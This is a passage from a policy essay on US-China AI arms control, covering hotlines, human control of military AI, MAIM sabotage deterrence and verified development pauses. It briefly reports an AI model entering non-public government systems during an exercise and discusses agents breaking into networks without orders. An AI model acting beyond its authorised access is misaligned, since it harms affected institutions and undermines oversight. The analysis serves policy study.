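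The gap is wider for Shenzhen. Bessent said afterward that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Reuters, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In Xinhua's account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (ed. Xiong, 2026), Xi called for coordination on AI security risks but made no pledge about armed forces. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the two leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Neither Xinhua's account nor the Reuters story includes that phrase, so it is weak evidence of a further agreement. By November 28, neither government had explained how the military pledge would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans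 in charge of military AI* (2026).

It is also uncertain whether the promised exchange took place. As of November 17, the governments had still not announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, but neither his account nor Xinhua's describes a separate exchange there.

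The channel probably wasn't working yet either. A week before Shenzhen, the governments were still developing it and Bessent gave no start date (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*, 2026). Neither government had said publicly who would staff it, which incidents it would cover or what should happen after an alert. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, which gives them an early chance to settle these points.

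### Arms control or confidence-building

Before the Shenzhen meeting, Erica Lonergan (2026) argued in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the September agreements were confidence-building measures, not arms control. They don't restrain either country's AI or change the balance of power between the two, and they include no enforcement or verification. Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps that make rivals' conduct easier to read. In her view, they could reduce tension and the risk that an accident escalates.

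The 1961 definition is broader because it requires military cooperation between potential enemies but no limit on weapons. By that standard, a military hotline is arms control. An agreement without verification is weaker but still qualifies, as in Schelling's example of a test moratorium.

It is less clear whether the AI channel is military. A treasury secretary negotiated it, and most of the risks he described come from commercial models or criminals. If the channel carries only news about such risks, it counts as arms control only under the extended reading. A warning that a runaway American model had entered a Chinese military network would also count under the strict reading, because it could prevent a war. The pledge about military decisions fits the definition more clearly, if China did make it.

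Lonergan therefore disagrees with the 1961 definition mostly over the label. Her label is useful because it discourages either government from presenting a telephone line as a limit on the race.

### How a message could prevent a war

Suppose an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese port's computers without orders. Chinese analysts trace the intrusion to the United States but can't tell why it happened. If they think an attack has begun, they may retaliate or put forces on alert, and American commanders will see the alert without knowing its cause. In a prompt message, American officials could explain the accident, identify the affected machines and say when the agent will be shut down. Chinese officials could check some of those details and would have a reason to wait before responding.

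A notice that an incident was accidental helps only if an attacker would be less likely to send it than a government that had caused an accident. For example, Chinese officials might put the chance of a deliberate attack at 40 percent and expect Washington to send a notice after 80 percent of accidents but only 20 percent of attacks. A notice would then lower their estimate to about 14 percent, and the absence of one would raise it to about 73 percent. A channel therefore makes silence more alarming, and a government that opens one and then hides an embarrassing accident may be worse off than if it had never opened it.

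The United States and the Soviet Union set up their first hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1967 Washington used it to explain fleet movements in the Mediterranean that Moscow might have thought hostile, according to the defense journal The Watch. The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement was meant to keep such misunderstandings from arising, without requiring either navy to give up ships. Ships had to keep clear of the other navy's formations and could not simulate attacks by aiming weapons at its ships. The agreement also required advance warning of dangerous exercises, and officers from both navies met every year to discuss violations.

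In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, which exchanged routine notices, including notices of missile launches. Routine traffic lets staff on each side learn what a normal message looks like and confirm before a crisis that the line works. An AI channel that carried nothing until the first emergency would lack both advantages.

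China and the United States have tried similar measures with less success. According to an article in War on the Rocks, they announced a secure presidential telephone link in 1998 and agreed on a military one in 2008. China then cut off direct military dialogue in 2022. A government that suspends contact to show displeasure may do so during the kind of crisis the line is meant for. Doshi (2020) judged the two countries' agreements on naval and air encounters less binding, detailed and effective than the 1972 agreement. The research institute CNAS (2024) wrote that successful confidence-building measures have been rare anywhere, but it saw promise in verifiable ones that build on existing safety rules at sea and in the air.

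According to the Stimson Center, the United States and the Soviet Union were helped to their agreements by conditions that the United States and China lack: relations were improving, the two militaries were roughly equal, and both governments wanted to spend less. The first condition may hold better now than a few years ago. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a fragile rapprochement. The other two don't hold for AI, since the United States has far more computing power than China and neither country wants to spend less on it.

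Mistrust may also limit what the dialogue produces. Jeannette Chu, a former American export control attaché in Beijing, supports talks partly because Washington can learn from them where Chinese AI is succeeding, failing, or vulnerable. Chinese officials can see this too, so they may disclose little.

Even a reliable hotline can help prevent only wars that neither side wants. It would not restrain a government that had decided to fight before it fell further behind.

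### Incidents worth reporting

In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarized by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that the two governments have no shared criteria for when an incident deserves notice. One of them could mistake a technical failure for an attack. A Lawfare article suggests the 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement as a model. That agreement required each superpower to tell the other at once about an unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, and to report unidentified objects on its warning systems if they could create a risk of nuclear war. The duty to report depended on how dangerous the event could become, whatever its technical cause.

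The same approach would work for AI. A government should report an incident if the other government is likely to detect it and could mistake it for a hostile act, or if the harm could spread to the other country. In June 2026, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service that reports health statistics. If it had entered a Chinese government system, Washington should have told Beijing. The standard would also cover a model that helped terrorists make a pathogen, though mainly on the extended reading, but not one that gave a single customer bad medical advice.

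Bessent cited a case in which the Chinese model Kimi sent sensitive Chinese data to the American company Anthropic. There was no break-in, but Beijing could easily have suspected espionage, so a quick explanation from Washington would have been useful.

A near miss in spring 2026 is harder to fit. An analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to produce an intelligence report, which falsely indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. American forces prepared to intercept the ship, according to Biddle's *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (2026). Lillis and Cohen first reported in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026) that the forces nearly boarded it because of the report.

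An incident channel would not have corrected the report, because the officers who believed it had no incident to declare. They could have asked Beijing about the cargo, but Beijing would have denied that it contained weapons parts whether or not it did. The channel would have been most useful after a boarding, when Washington needed to explain its mistake before China responded.

### Human control of weapons

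In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Brookings Institution's *Steps toward AI governance* distinguishes between measures that make military crises involving AI less likely and measures that reduce their consequences. Human control of nuclear weapons makes war less likely because a person can doubt a false alarm that a machine would act on, and because neither government has to fear that the other's software will launch weapons by itself. It could also limit the damage, because leaders who control their weapons can pause, spare cities or accept a truce, while an automatic system might keep firing after both governments wanted to stop.

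Neither government can inspect the other's launch software, so the 2024 statement depends on self-interest. Each has good reason to avoid launching missiles by mistake, and would probably keep humans in charge whatever the other did. But a government might want to automate retaliation if it feared a first strike would kill its leaders. The statement offers little protection against that temptation, which grows as a weaker country falls further behind.

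Human involvement also doesn't ensure good judgment. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) identifies the danger as AI speeding up escalation and overwhelming decision-makers with information. Humans were involved throughout the near miss over the Chinese ship. To prevent a repeat, officers would need time and independent evidence to check a model's output.

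The Shenzhen pledge covers more weapons but is less precise. Bessent first referred to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions". The first version would seem to forbid a ship's guns from automatically shooting down incoming missiles, which some navies already allow. The second permits that but leaves "major" undefined. *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*, in The Jerusalem Post, reports a narrower and more practical proposal to require human control of consequential cyberattacks. It would cover one of the likelier ways AI could start a crisis, although an agent acting without orders could still break the rule.

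### Compute facts the channel could carry

None of these measures limits compute. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026), and Washington tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The talks therefore do almost nothing to lower the cost of preparing for war. The two governments could still use them to share information about compute, which might make the competition calmer.

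News of accidents would be the easiest information to exchange. If a fire destroyed a large Chinese data center, American officials might worry that Beijing would blame them. If China told them it considered the fire an accident, they would know not to prepare for retaliation. The message would reveal little, since satellites would probably show the fire anyway. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, similarly thinks cooperation might begin with limited technical information that isn't sensitive.

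Advance notice of very large training runs would resemble the Cold War notices of missile launches. A government could give the start date, expected length and approximate amount of compute without naming the site. The other side would then be less likely to mistake a planned run for a secret rush to superintelligence. Radar and satellites can detect a missile launch, but a training run shows little from outside except heavy power use, so neither government could be sure that the other had reported all its runs. Before it could give notice, Washington would also have to require American companies to report their runs, and its reviews of advanced models are still voluntary.

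Notice of a training run could even do harm. If Beijing learned that an American company was about to train a model far larger than any Chinese company could attempt, it might become more afraid of falling permanently behind. Annual totals of computing capacity would be less dramatic and would more directly address the kind of overestimate that drove Schelling's missile race. But they would calm the competition only if each government believed the other's figures, and a channel without inspections gives them little reason to.

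## Deterrence by threatening data centers

A hotline can correct a misunderstanding, but it can't reassure a government that expects its rival to dominate it. Two proposals address that fear. The first would have each country threaten its rival's data centers so that neither dares to seek dominance. The second would instead have the United States promise not to use superior AI to threaten its rivals' existence, and take steps to make that promise believable.

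### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They called their central idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear standoff known as mutual assured destruction. The argument has five steps:

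1. A country that builds superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, might gain weapons that defeat its rivals' nuclear deterrent. If it lost control of the system instead, the result could be just as bad for everyone else. Its rivals' survival is at risk either way.
2. The likeliest route is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their own successors without human help. Even if this only made research ten times faster, a decade of progress would take a year.
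3. Rivals would rather disable such a project than wait for it to succeed.
4. They could do so, because the most advanced AI depends on enormous data centers that are easy to find and hard to protect. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and could raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.
5. A government that understands all this has little reason to make a bid for dominance.

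The possible responses range from spying to covert sabotage to open attack, though the paper considers physical attacks probably unnecessary. It claims to describe an existing situation, not to advocate attacking anyone. To keep the standoff stable, governments would make clear which actions would lead to which responses, agree not to fortify their data centers, and allow inspections to identify those that run only ordinary services. The standoff would eventually give way to slow, jointly supervised development of superintelligence.

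### Are data centers more like cities or missiles?

Schelling compared two opposing retaliatory forces to an exchange of hostages. He thought weapons that could devastate cities but not hit the enemy's missiles had a strange virtue because they did not tempt either side to strike first, whereas missiles exposed to attack did.

Like cities, data centers are not a country's main means of retaliation. If China disabled American data centers, American forces could disable China's the next day. Striking first therefore gains little, as long as the means of retaliation don't depend on the data centers attacked. That may change as armed forces rely more on AI. If a country ran its best cyberweapons in the same buildings as its most advanced models, an enemy could gain by striking first, and the country would have a reason to use those weapons before losing them.

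In other ways, data centers are more like exposed missiles, because disabling a rival's leading AI project removes a danger the attacker fears, while destroying a city does little to reduce the threat from its country's weapons. Sabotage also has to happen before the rival finishes, whereas a country can retaliate for a nuclear attack after it happens. A government that doesn't know how close its rival is to finishing must risk acting too early or too late. If acting too late could mean losing its independence, it will tend to act early.

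Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that MAIM inverts the logic of nuclear deterrence, which kept the peace because neither side could win by striking first. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* also notes that retaliation is not the core of MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, agree that MAIM relies on preemption rather than retaliation, and say the nuclear comparison is only a teaching aid. This clears up the analogy but doesn't make the standoff safer, because Schelling worried about forces designed to act first.

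The same disagreement affects how one reads the ABM Treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* cites the treaty as a precedent for leaving data centers exposed, but the treaty also let each country protect some of the missiles it needed for retaliation. By that logic, protecting data centers that support military communications would be safer and less alarming than fortifying one that is about to train a superintelligence. This distinction is hard to apply because one data center can do both.

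### Red lines, hidden compute and escalation

Deterrence works only if a rival knows what it must not do. Hendrycks and Khoja propose recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research on their own, as a red line. MIRI, a research institute that favors stopping the development of superintelligence, objects in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that a government that waited until then to react would have almost no margin for error. Companies also automate research gradually, so no single step may seem to justify an attack. MIRI adds that a recursion might move too quickly for a rival to notice and respond.

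Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, by most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, and that a red line can be vague. They note that the United States has never specified which cyberattacks on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has brought down its power grid. But everyone would notice if the grid went down, while a foreign government might not know how much of a laboratory's research was automated.

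Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, lists limited visibility as one way AI differs from nuclear weapons. Satellites can find a large data center but can't show what it is computing. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that governments could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a government can't credibly threaten a dangerous project until it knows which project is dangerous. MIRI suggests red lines that are easier to monitor, such as limits on making advanced chips or gathering them in one place. These limits would prevent anyone from developing the most advanced AI, so they would work more like a limit on compute than like MAIM.

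It is also doubtful that sabotage would work. Mazarr writes that neither country could hit hundreds of the other's AI sites without using nuclear weapons. MIRI reports that in tabletop exercises, American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed the projects without stopping them. A few exercises are weak evidence, but the result makes sense if developers can repair the damage and resume from an earlier copy of the model. Hendrycks and Khoja stress, however, that the supply chains for the best chips are fragile and that protecting a project would take money and time. Sabotage would work best against a project that depends on one enormous site.

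Even a credible threat of sabotage might not persuade a country to stop its AI project. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) argued that the country loses the project whether it gives it up or a rival sabotages it. Suppose success is worth 100, the project costs 10, and sabotage works 80 percent of the time. Continuing has an expected value of 20 minus 10, or 10, while stopping is worth nothing. Sabotage would have to succeed more than 90 percent of the time to change the decision. Otherwise the rival would have to threaten something besides the project, and MIRI warns that such punishments are more likely to escalate.

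Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping a rival altogether. If the harshest threats apply only to the riskiest methods, developers may choose safer ones. If a country instead fortifies its project and refuses to negotiate, others will learn something about its intentions. These benefits are much smaller than preventing bids for dominance.

Mazarr and his RAND colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would watch the other so intently that it would be likely to misread what it saw. Hendrycks and Khoja attribute this danger to the race for superintelligence. They are right that governments would spy on and fear each other even without a doctrine of sabotage, but the doctrine would give them a reason to suspect an attack whenever a large training run failed, and large training runs often have faults.

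Such threats have moved beyond theory. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published in August 2026 by the Washington research institute CNAS, called on Washington to consider attacking Chinese data centers to keep China from reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Wilkins (2026) in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*. AGI usually means AI that matches people at a wide variety of tasks. The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), in *"Extremely Reckless"* (2026), objected that the proposal used a hypothetical technology to justify attacking civilian infrastructure. The proposal is also less balanced than MAIM, because if the United States kept its own project while destroying China's, it would be using military force to deny China AGI.

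### Why a weaker country might choose war

Suppose China expects the United States to become overwhelmingly powerful in three years. The United States could offer generous terms today, but China would later be too weak to enforce them. China would therefore have to weigh going to war now, while it can still fight, against the risk of domination later.

Suppose that domination would do China 100 units of harm and a war would do 30. If China sees a 50 percent chance of domination, the expected harm from waiting is 50. A war certain to remove the danger would do only 30, so China would prefer to fight. But if the war only cut the chance of domination to 25 percent, the expected harm from fighting would be 30 plus 25, or 55, and waiting would be better.

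MAIM therefore has two opposing effects on the risk of war. It may lower the chance that either country bids for dominance, but it keeps data centers vulnerable, which makes an attack on them more likely to succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage could be an alternative to war, but they concede that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their models.

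Governments have considered preventive war more often than they have started one. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s, but let China build the bomb. Experts disagree widely about the risk from AI. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines what would make a preventive war over AI more likely. According to the newsletter Import AI's summary, the answer depends on whether people believe in powerful AI. Warning officials about what AI might do could therefore also frighten them into attacking.

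Mazarr thinks neither government currently expects a sudden, decisive shift. He expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and unevenly, with years between many discoveries and their practical use. If he is right, there may never be an obvious moment to attack. But American talk of permanent dominance could persuade Beijing that such a moment is coming, and Beijing might act on that belief even if it is wrong.

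Some researchers propose protecting AI systems to make attacks on them less useful. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) calls for a more resilient AI ecosystem. Mazarr would disperse, conceal and defend data centers, and have both countries pledge not to attack each other's AI progress. In the example above, such measures could mean that a war only halves the danger instead of removing it. But they would also protect a project that really was aimed at dominance, so the weaker country would still have reason to be afraid.

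### A promise of restraint

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) addresses that fear by proposing that the United States convince its adversaries that it wouldn't threaten their existence, even if its AI made this easy. This would not require the United States to slow down or give up its lead.

Such a promise is hard to believe because superior AI might make the United States so strong that it no longer cared about the penalties for breaking its word. Its leaders or their aims might also change, and a president who sincerely promised restraint could not guarantee what a successor would do with far more power.

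Large sacrifices made to show goodwill don't necessarily help. Suppose dominating China would be worth 100 to an aggressive American government. If Washington sacrificed 20 to show goodwill, an aggressive government would be willing to do the same, since this might prevent a Chinese attack and let it collect the 100 later. But if Washington faced a penalty of 120 only for breaking a promise not to dominate China, even an aggressive government would do better by keeping the promise. In Patell and Guest's model, the penalty must be at least as large as the gain from domination. Angry voters and a damaged reputation would probably not be enough.

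They suggest combining several modest measures:

- American developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their AI systems should behave.
- Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike, and allow fewer exceptions to the rules for reporting covert action.
- The Pentagon could give Congress more information about secret weapons developed with AI.

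One earlier bill on war powers covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so an attack carried out by machines in an afternoon might not have counted. A later government could also repeal the laws or retrain the AI systems. New rules for secret AI weapons might even alarm Beijing by suggesting that such weapons were nearly ready.

One of the more speculative ideas uses compute to guarantee that a country won't attack. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it didn't control and use them remotely. If it attacked an adversary, the host could seize or destroy the chips unless the United States overpowered the host at the same time. The guarantee would be large and tangible, but it would lose value if American factories could quickly replace the chips. The host might also threaten to seize them in an unrelated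 dispute.

Patell and Guest also consider weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks, and systems that automatically disable important American assets if the United States strikes first. Both depend on sensors that neither side can fool. An adversary that could fake an American first strike might trigger the shutdown of American data centers just before attacking, so the safeguard could make a crisis more dangerous.

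The proposal is more promising if Beijing is uncertain. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 60 percent chance that AI can make a country overwhelmingly powerful, a 70 percent chance that the United States would get there first, and an 80 percent chance that it would then dominate China, which together give about a 34 percent chance of domination. With the costs used earlier, a war certain to remove the danger is worth fighting if the chance of domination is above 30 percent. If American restraint lowered the last estimate from 80 to 50 percent, the total would fall to 21 percent, and Beijing would no longer have a reason to fight, even though it would still distrust Washington.

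Hendrycks and Khoja say countries cannot trust a rival's assurances about superintelligence. This argument is persuasive if a country is sure its rival will gain overwhelming power and want to use it, but less so if it doubts either. Some Americans may also see restraint as a concession to China. Patell and Guest answer that avoiding a ruinous war would benefit the United States, which sometimes designed its Cold War nuclear forces for stability instead of victory. Washington's call for "unquestioned" technological dominance is a more immediate obstacle. Beijing is unlikely to believe a promise of restraint until American officials explain how it fits with seeking dominance.

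### Moving data centers away from cities

*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends building large data centers in remote areas, as the superpowers did with missile silos, so that an attack wouldn't endanger a city. Remote siting is useful even if governments never adopt MAIM, because data centers are already targets in conventional wars. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States.

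However, a remote data center may be a more tempting target, because an attacker that expects to kill a few technicians may hesitate less than one that expects to kill thousands of people. But a government shouldn't use its own citizens as a shield, and their presence might not deter a rival that feared for its survival. Remote siting is therefore worthwhile for damage limitation, though it may make an attack slightly more likely.

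Distance also doesn't protect people who depend on the same electricity or online services. An attack on a power plant that supplies both a data center and a city could cut power to hospitals. New sites would be safer with separate power supplies, and essential public services should have backups elsewhere. The government's plan to open parts of military bases to data centers may make new sites less safe. A base may be far from a city, but a commercial data center there looks more like a military target.

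### Which purposes the proposals serve

MAIM is only partly arms control, because its threats require no cooperation. Agreements to allow inspections or leave data centers unfortified would require it. Patell and Guest describe unilateral restraint and leave a version involving several countries for later research. The restraint would become reciprocal if, for example, Beijing pledged not to attack American data centers in return. Under Schelling's approach, Washington could begin alone and continue only if Beijing responded.

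Restraint is a better starting point than MAIM for making war less likely. Its modest measures might reassure Beijing a little, and the United States would lose little if they failed. If MAIM failed, the result could be an attack on a nuclear power based on mistaken intelligence. MAIM might discourage a reckless bid for dominance, but that benefit depends on finding the right project and disabling it without starting a wider war. Protecting data centers would reduce the temptation to attack, especially if both countries did it gradually and explained what they were doing.

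MAIM could limit damage if governments kept their responses small and spared civilian services, but nothing guarantees that the victim would show the same restraint. Once a war has started, restraint does little to reduce damage, except where it limits the weapons themselves.

Neither proposal reliably lowers costs. Under MAIM, both countries would spend more on sabotage and on defending against it, and each side's spending would offset the other's. MAIM would save money only if the standoff led both countries to slow their projects. New laws and reporting rules are cheap, but a guarantee large enough to bind an aggressive government could be extremely expensive.

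On the extended reading, MAIM has a stronger claim, because threatening only fully automated AI research might delay the work most likely to escape human control. Restraint does not slow that work, and locking respect for sovereignty into every future AI system could even make accidents harder to correct, since engineers may need to change a system's goals after discovering a mistake.

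## A verified limit or pause on AI development

Some researchers want the United States and China to agree to limit AI development and to inspect each other's data centers to verify compliance. Neither threats of sabotage nor promises of restraint would establish an agreed limit. The proposed agreement would resemble the ABM Treaty but need far more intrusive inspections, because chips are harder to check than missile launchers.

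### A draft treaty against superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a complete treaty for MIRI. Its main limit applies to training, which it measures by the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to make a model:

- The draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in 2025, took about three times as many.
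- For a run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be at the data center, approve the run in writing and confirm that it used only methods on an approved list.
- Smaller runs would need no permission.

The draft also limits hardware. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 NVIDIA H100 chips into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At a realistic speed, they would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so the owner of a small undeclared cluster could not easily train a banned model. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data center, and the two governments could jointly cap annual production.

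A fixed limit on operations weakens as algorithms improve. If the number of operations needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, then after four years a run of 10²⁴ operations achieves what once took about 80 times as many. The draft therefore also bans research into more efficient training and better AI chips. Inspectors would interview researchers and track where they worked, which is much more intrusive than counting machines.

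At first, the United States and China would be the only members of the treaty's governing council, and each would have a veto. A technical body would coordinate inspections, and both countries would also run their own. Either could request access to a suspicious site within 24 hours, but the council would have to approve the inspection unanimously, so either country could block inspections on its own territory. This is a serious flaw, because a refusal would look suspicious without revealing what was at the site.

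A government accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. The council could then demand more monitoring, the surrender of chips or sanctions, though the veto would protect the two strongest members from all of these. As a last resort, any member could act alone, through sabotage, seizure or a military strike. The others would promise not to treat a proportionate attack as a provocation.

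A country could leave the treaty on 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up its large clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. It is hard to imagine a superpower giving these up once it had decided to leave. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist yet, and suggest building up to it in stages, starting with hotlines and information exchanges.

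### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project released *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario it calls "a recommendation, not a prediction". Under its Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They develop AI more slowly, pause in 2035 when it reaches the level of the best human experts, and restart in 2040. Co-author Thomas Larsen told Axios, in *First look* (2026), that development should take perhaps a decade instead of one year. Even so, the economy would roughly double every year, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with co-author Daniel Kokotajlo.

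Each country would declare its computing power, allow inspectors to count its chips, and train models only in audited data centers. Chip factories, large buyers and data centers would have to register and accept inspections. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares these requirements to ordinary food regulation. Developers would also have to make their research public, so that nobody could hide a dangerous breakthrough.

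The plan aims to track 98.5 percent of chips, according to the news summary *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026). The remaining 1.5 percent of the 15 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI counted worldwide in January 2026 would be about 225,000, more than twice as many chips as Harithas counted in the largest American training cluster of his time. The untracked chips would probably have many different owners, but a government that gathered them in one place could do a lot with them. In a follow-up post, *Additional research for Plan A*, the team says it remains substantially uncertain about covert projects.

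Plan A relies less on military force than the draft treaty. Each country would keep its newest computers where the other could reach them, so a government that broke the agreement would risk losing the machines it needed to exploit the breach. Plan A also lets computing power keep growing and tries to slow improvements in algorithms, whereas the draft treaty restricts both.

### Checking chips and their use

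Inspectors would have to confirm that declared data centers were doing only permitted work, and that no large undeclared ones existed. Some of the methods are old and simple, while others are still experimental:

| Method | What it can show | Ready now? |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site, with cameras | Declared chips have not moved | Yes |
| Satellites and power records | Large undeclared data centers | Yes |
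| Following chips from the factory | New chips reach declared sites | Yes, with access to factories |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and banned research | Yes, but unevenly |
| Slow connections between chips | Large training runs are impractical | Partly |
| Repeating a sample of the work | Operators reported their work truthfully | In development |
| Secure monitoring built into chips | Where a chip is and what it is doing | No |

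*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says physical inspections could start immediately if governments let inspectors in. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to find sites with 100,000 chips easily and those with 10,000 fairly easily. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite hard to find. They cite an estimate that monitoring hardware able to withstand tampering by a government would take two to five years of work.

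Limiting the connections between chips could hinder the training of AI models while still letting existing models run. During training, racks of chips constantly send each other large updates to the model, while a rack that answers customers' questions sends out mostly text. If inspectors limited each rack to 10 megabytes per second, sending one update to a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would take about 28 hours. Ordinary training would be too slow to be practical, but engineers are developing methods that send updates less often, so the limit might stop working.

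Inspectors could also record the data entering and leaving a rack and repeat some of the work on another machine to check that the results match. If they repeat one job in every thousand, chosen at random, an operator who disguises 5,000 banned jobs has less than a one percent chance of escaping detection.

Different methods can also compensate for each other's weaknesses. If three independent methods each have a 40 percent chance of exposing a secret project within a year, together they have a 78 percent chance. But a government that controls the site, the staff and the power company might defeat several methods at once, so the true figure would be lower.

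Inspectors can no longer verify a limit on AI development just by distinguishing training from ordinary use. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable enough to contribute much to building superintelligence. AI systems now do a growing share of the leading laboratories' research, so a data center that only runs finished models could still help to design a banned one. If inspectors cannot tell what chips are being used for, the draft treaty requires the owner to switch them off. That would let an agreement begin before the verification technology is ready, but it could mean giving up a lot of useful computing.

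### Why time runs out

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models how long a pause between two rivals could last. In the model, one country leads and the other is six months behind. Both stop improving their AI, and then the follower secretly resumes. The leader has to respond before the follower catches up.

At the beginning of the pause, catching up takes 12 months, twice as long as the original lead. In the model, about four-fifths of the follower's progress initially comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and these help less as the follower approaches a leader that is standing still. If the speeds are constant, the catch-up time is

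*T* = (1/*d*) × ln(1 + *dG*/*a*),

where *G* is the gap, *a* is the progress the follower makes by itself each month, and *d* is the share of the remaining gap that it closes each month by copying. Suppose the gap is 100 units and the follower makes 3.3 units of progress a month by itself and closes another 13 percent of the gap by copying. At first it gains about 16 units a month, which would close the gap in six months. But copying brings in less each month, so catching up takes about 12.

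Both countries keep acquiring chips during the pause. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so a secret project that starts later has more compute. The follower could catch up in 8.6 months after a 12-month pause, and in 5.74 months after a 24-month pause. The leader is then as far ahead as before the pause but has less than half as much time to respond.

Whether the agreement survives depends on what each country would gain by cheating. Gan gives each country 2.5 points if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1 if they race, which is what happens if a cheat is caught in time. If the chance of being caught in time is *p*, cheating is worth *p* + 3.2(1 − *p*) on average, which is no better than complying once *p* reaches about 32 percent. As the window shortens, inspectors must work harder to keep the same chance of catching a cheat in time. But neither country will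 spend more on inspections than the 1.5 points it gains by cooperating instead of racing. At the cost Gan assumes, that covers enough inspection only while the window is at least 6.89 months, and the window falls below that at month 18.9.

| Assumption changed | Last month in which cooperation can work |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Responding takes a month | 14.8 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
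| Both do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never begins |

Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause safer and therefore more valuable to both countries. When inspections cost half as much, cooperation works until too little of the planned three-year pause is left for a country that cheats to catch up.

These dates are not forecasts, because Gan chose the payoffs and inspection costs for illustration and took the six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgments. The results are sensitive to such choices. If Gan uses the risks from the underlying scenario, in which full-speed development has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, cooperation works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would not restart even if it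 caught the follower cheating. With a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, cooperation fails almost immediately.

A 32 percent chance of detection is also much lower than most governments would accept, since about two out of three attempts to cheat would succeed. The countries would need six times as much inspection to catch nine out of ten attempts in time, far more than they would pay for in the model.

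The finding that cooperation eventually ends is more reliable than any of the dates, because it depends mainly on compute continuing to grow. Plan A's pause would last 60 months, much longer than cooperation lasts in any row of the table. But if both countries also stopped adding chips, the response window would stay at about 12 months in Gan's model. The draft treaty's optional cap on chip production could therefore do more to preserve an agreement than its drafters claim. Secret improvements in algorithms could still shorten the window.

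### The trouble with parity

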